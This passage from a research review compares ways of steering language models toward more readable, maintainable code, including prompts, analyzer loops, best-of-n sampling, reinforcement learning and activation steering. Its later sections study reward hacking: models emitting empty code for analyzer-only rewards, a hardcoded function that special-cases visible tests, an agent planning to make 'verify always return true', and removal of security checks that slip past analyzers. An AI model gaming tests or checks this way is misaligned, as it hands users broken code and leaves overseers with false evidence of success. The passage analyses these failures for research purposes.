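Kadam's lightest intervention adds a sentence naming the desired quality to the prompt. With a single call, this increased the number of issues per thousand lines by 4.0 to 7.1 on all four models. The programs also became 9% to 14% longer, which further increased the number of issues in each. Cognitive complexity and the judge's ratings barely changed. With four calls, the instruction seemed to help, but only because the experiment then used the analyzer to pick the best of the four answers.

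The benchmark tasks already included a requirement such as clear names or short functions, so the result shows the effect of a second request for quality. A first request might have a larger effect. Kadam cites another experiment in which telling a model to act as someone who "follows best coding practices for maintainability" reduced both Pylint findings and complexity, though slightly fewer programs were correct.

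Instructions also seem to lose their effect as a program grows. *SlopCodeBench* had 15 agents repeatedly extend their own programs, and the best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions with a complexity score above 10, rose in 77% of the runs. According to Kadam, guidance about quality lowered the initial erosion but did not affect how fast it grew. Suppose erosion starts at 40% and rises by five points with each extension. If guidance lowers the start to 30%, erosion still reaches 40% after two extensions.

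More capable models may need less guidance. When Kadam ran *SlopCodeBench* on thirteen current models, those that solved more repository tasks produced much less erosion (correlation −0.97).

In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, measured feedback changed erosion far more than guidance did. For three of their four models, however, most of the improvement on this benchmark came from splitting functions. Here the stronger pressure widened the gap between the score and the amount of branching a reader has to follow.

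### Returning the analyzer's report

Kadam's analyzer loop resembles the one by Blyth and colleagues. The model receives up to three findings per round from Pylint and two security tools. The loop keeps a revision only if it has fewer findings and passes the example tests in the prompt. Kadam tested the loop with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's rating |
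|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 21.37 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| Analyzer loop, four calls | 7.81 | 7.75 | 4.53 |
| Best of four answers | 15.32 | 7.26 | 4.73 |

The loop removed 63% of the issues and best-of-four sampling only 28%, yet the judge preferred the best-of-four programs. The loop didn't improve cognitive complexity, which was averaged per function. Splitting functions would normally have lowered that average, so the loop probably fixed mostly other issues, such as breaches of naming and documentation conventions.

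The judge's rating rose from 4.30 to 4.53, so the loop's code was apparently better than a single answer. The rating also rose with gpt-oss-120b and the larger Gemma model. But with the smaller Gemma model, it fell from 3.96 to 3.84 while the issue count fell by more than 60%.

Before anyone optimizes it, the issue count is a good guide to which model writes better code. Across single answers from the thirteen models, issues per thousand lines had a correlation of −0.96 with success on new programming-contest problems, and the judge's rating had a correlation of 0.90 with the same success rate. When two measures correlate with a third at a and b, their correlation with each other must lie between

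ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here means between −0.99 and −0.74. So models with fewer issues also got clearly better ratings.

After the loop, fewer issues no longer meant better code. gpt-oss-120b had 11.31 issues per thousand lines, about half as many as Claude Opus 5.5 had in its single answers. But the judge rated gpt-oss-120b's code lower, at 3.75 compared with 4.30 for Opus, and its cognitive complexity was higher, at 9.79 compared with 7.68. The judge was Opus, which might prefer its own code, but a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave Opus the same rank among the models.

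The human ratings offer some evidence that the issue count tracks readability and maintainability. Kadam personally rated 440 programs on both qualities without knowing which model or technique had produced them. The ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with issue counts, far stronger than in most earlier research. Part of this correlation probably arises because the sample mixed models of very different ability, and weak models write code that has more issues and is also worse in other ways.

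A second engineer rated 383 of the same programs. In the combined ratings, no technique differed reliably from best-of-four sampling. The loop scored 0.14 points lower, and the true difference could be anywhere from −0.40 to +0.12. The ratings therefore don't show that the loop made the code worse, but they make it unlikely that removing half the remaining issues improved it by more than about 0.12 points. If the correlation of −0.81 reflected an effect of the issues themselves, raters should have noticed a much larger improvement.

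The loop also seems to break some programs. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved on three benchmarks. HumanEval+ has short Python problems with extensive hidden tests, the contest problems appeared after the model's training ended, and DeepSWE has long tasks in real repositories.

| Benchmark | One answer | Analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| New contest problems | 69.8% | 72.2% |
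| DeepSWE | 75.2% | 66.2% |

On HumanEval+, the loop also lowered the larger Gemma model's score by 9.9 percentage points and the smaller one's by 5.1, but raised gpt-oss-120b's by 3.6. Evidently, the loop could break behaviour that only the hidden tests checked, even when the code passed the example tests.

It is unclear how much weight these losses deserve. The models may have seen HumanEval+ during training, and a model that already solves 96% of the problems has far more room to get worse than to improve. On the new contest problems, no technique differed reliably from a single answer on any of the four models, although the test could have missed losses below about six points. Opus's drop on DeepSWE is unlikely to come from its training data, since the tasks came out about a month after that data ended. But the other three models showed no reliable loss there.

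### Choosing among more candidates

In Kadam's experiment, best-of-n sampling discards candidates that fail the example tests and ranks the rest by their analyzer findings. The independent checks were cognitive complexity, the judge, and two benchmarks of whether programs both work and are secure. Each check covered four models, giving 16 comparisons per technique. Best-of-four sampling matched or beat quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing agent and retrieved examples in at least 13 of the 16 comparisons with each.

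So an analyzer can be useful for choosing between finished programs even when having the model fix its findings one by one helps less. This is possibly because a program with few findings may have been better written from the start, whereas one the model revised to remove findings keeps its original design.

Sampling also comes closest to varying optimization strength alone, because only the number of candidates changes. As Kadam raised that number from one to sixteen, the issue count kept falling, but both Gemma models passed fewer of the hidden HumanEval+ tests. On one security benchmark, the larger model's share of programs that were both working and secure also fell beyond four candidates.

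Generating more candidates raises the chance that one passes the examples by luck and also looks tidy. Kadam notes that earlier work on imperfect checks predicts this. The pattern also fits the math of best-of-n sampling when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. However, it concerns correctness, and the contest problems showed no clear loss, so readability doesn't necessarily decline in the same way.

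Kadam also compared 66 more elaborate published methods with best-of-n sampling on the larger Gemma model. Only one reliably beat best-of-n on the quality it targeted, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. Of the 15 methods that targeted readability or maintainability, 13 scored higher on Pylint than a single answer, but none by more than 1.35 points on the ten-point scale.

### Training on the score

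Reinforcement learning optimizes the model itself. Kadam trained both Gemma models with a reward for programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings. The table compares the larger model's results with those from weaker forms of optimization.

| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.52 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Quality instruction, best of four | 24.73 | 8.94 | 4.03 |
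| Analyzer loop, four calls | 10.19 | 9.01 | 3.94 |
| Best of four answers | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Trained model, best of four answers | 12.93 | 8.39 | 4.51 |

The trained model did no worse than the untrained one on the last two measures, so harm did not simply grow with optimization pressure. The smaller Gemma model's rating rose after training, from 4.27 to 4.44. But the additional pressure mostly just lowered the issue count. Training removed a third of the issues that remained after best-of-four sampling and barely changed the other measures. Each training run lasted between several hours and a few days, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a large laboratory trains on such a reward for much longer.

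The result is different when the reward leaves out correctness. REAL, a training method that Yao and colleagues published in 2025, rewards models for code that satisfies both program analysis and tests. Kadam calls it the clearest attempt to train for security, maintainability and correctness together. When Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone, the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain nothing for the analyzer to flag.

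REAL avoids this by adding the reward for correctness. How the two parts are combined matters, though. Suppose 60% of a model's honest programs pass their tests and 30% have no findings. If the reward is a weighted sum, with weight w on quality and 1 − w on tests, then

average reward for an honest program = 0.3w + 0.6(1 − w)

reward for an empty program = w

The empty program earns more once w exceeds 0.46, so it would still come out ahead if the two parts had equal weight. On hard tasks where only 10% of honest programs pass, the threshold falls to 0.13. The empty program earns nothing if the reward requires both passing tests and a clean report, as in Kadam's experiment.

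REAL measures maintainability with MyPy, a tool that checks whether a Python program uses types consistently. MyPy could catch a version of fee(order) that sometimes returns text instead of a number, but it would not flag a helper called handle_remaining_cases or a docstring that says "Calculate the other fee." Kadam also notes that REAL's evaluation uses the same detectors as its reward. A better result therefore shows that the training worked, but not that readers would find the code clearer.

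The maintainability index can also reward missing code. Kadam cites a 2026 study by Islam and colleagues in which effectively empty output got a perfect index of 100% and no code smells. This happens because the formula subtracts points for volume, length and complexity. An agent could replace all of fee(order) with two lines to raise its score.

```python
def fee(order):
    return 40
```

Under the counting method that yields more operators and operands, the Halstead volume drops from about 157 to about 12 and Microsoft's maintainability index rises from about 60 to about 86, but the code now charges the wrong amount for every US parcel.

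A reward based only on static analysis doesn't always have this result. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which write a whole program at once and then refine it. In one version, the reward was the program's Pylint score, with no tests. The table shows the share of tasks that one of these models, DiffuCoder, solved in all three attempts.

| What the reward checks | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
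|---|---|---|
| Program passes its tests | 53.9% | 14.9% |
| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2% | 14.0% |
| Syntax is valid | 52.0% | 7.3% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 15.5% |

A model that solves two-thirds of the HumanEval tasks can't be writing mostly empty programs. Pylint also looks for errors such as undefined names, so its score may have tracked correctness more closely than a narrower check would. Training may also have stopped before the model found a shortcut.

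The high pass rate is also weaker evidence for Pylint than it looks, because rewarding any answer from which code could be extracted did almost as well on HumanEval. The main problem with the test-based reward was that nearly every program failed on hard tasks, so the model had little to learn from. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated the models on tests, which don't measure whether people understood the programs.

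### Steering toward comments, names and low complexity

In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) optimize readability metrics by changing a model's internal activations, without retraining it. Their method compares the activations for contrasting examples, such as well-commented and poorly commented code. The difference gives a direction, which the method adds to the activations while the model writes. It finds one direction each for comment density, naming conventions and low cyclomatic complexity, and keeps the three at right angles to reduce interference between them.

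A developer can adjust the strength of each steering direction, so the method can be used to study how harm grows with optimization pressure. In earlier work that Gao, He and colleagues build on, steering improved the intended behaviour in proportion to its strength, while the damage to the model's other abilities grew with the square of the strength. If one unit of steering produced a gain of four points and a loss of one, two units would produce a gain of eight and a loss of four, and four units would produce a gain and a loss of sixteen each. That work concerned resistance to attacks and bias, so the pattern may not hold for code.

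The method also relies on the disputed assumption that more comments and fewer branches make code more readable. To assess readability, the researchers ask the model yes-or-no questions about code and compare the probabilities it assigns to readable and unreadable versions. In a pilot experiment on one model, steering that improved its answers to such questions also shifted its code generation toward the readable version. These measures involve no human readers, so they can't show whether anyone understood the code better.

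An illustration in the paper hints at the difficulty. Three users criticize different aspects of a program, and a model revises it to satisfy all of them. A fourth user then finds it not readable enough because it lacks a formal docstring.

### Crude collapse and subtle gaming

Submitting an empty program is the easiest kind of gaming to detect, because a single test exposes it. Code written specifically for the tests is harder to catch. Suppose an agent can see three tests for fee(order): a 25 kg parcel to Ohio costs 30, a 5 kg standard parcel to Ohio costs 10, and a 5 kg parcel to France costs 40.

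```python
def fee(order):
    known = {("US", 25): 30, ("US", 5): 10, ("FR", 5): 40}
    return known.get((order.country, order.weight_kg), 10)
```

This version passes all three tests with a cyclomatic complexity of 1, but charges 10 instead of 60 for a 30 kg parcel to France. A reward for passing tests and keeping complexity low would be higher for this version than for the original. Tests that the agent hasn't seen would probably reveal the problem.

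Models do attempt such shortcuts. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to get past the tests "by making verify always return true". On a benchmark for detecting code that special-cases its tests, GPT-5, released in 2025, cheated in 76% of the tasks.

Hidden tests can't detect a change that makes code harder to read but leaves it correct. When an agent splits fee(order) badly, for example by creating a helper called handle_remaining_cases, every test still passes and the highest complexity score falls. Nothing in training or selection then penalizes the change, however strong the optimization pressure is.

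Some changes get past both the analyzer and the tests. In one study that Kadam cites, researchers added a static-analysis gate to protect the security of programs that a model was repeatedly refining. The rate of hidden security degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyzer's rules didn't detect the removal of defensive checks. Removing such checks also lowers complexity, as it did when GPT-4o mini dropped the check for too many rooms from the hotel-booking class.

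Kadam notes that training on human preferences tends to make a model's answers longer, while rewards based only on an analyzer push toward short or empty code. A judge-based readability reward could therefore favour long explanations and extra comments, while an analyzer-based one could favour leaving things out. Kadam found no study of code that separated these effects on length from real changes in quality.

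Few studies have used human reviewers to measure the subtler kind of failure. In a user study of CORE, a tool that asks models to fix code-quality warnings, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyzer. Only 9% of the tool-feedback studies and 21% of the training studies in Kadam's review used any human evaluation. Even in Kadam's own experiment, the raters scored programs against a rubric and didn't have to work out what any of them would return.
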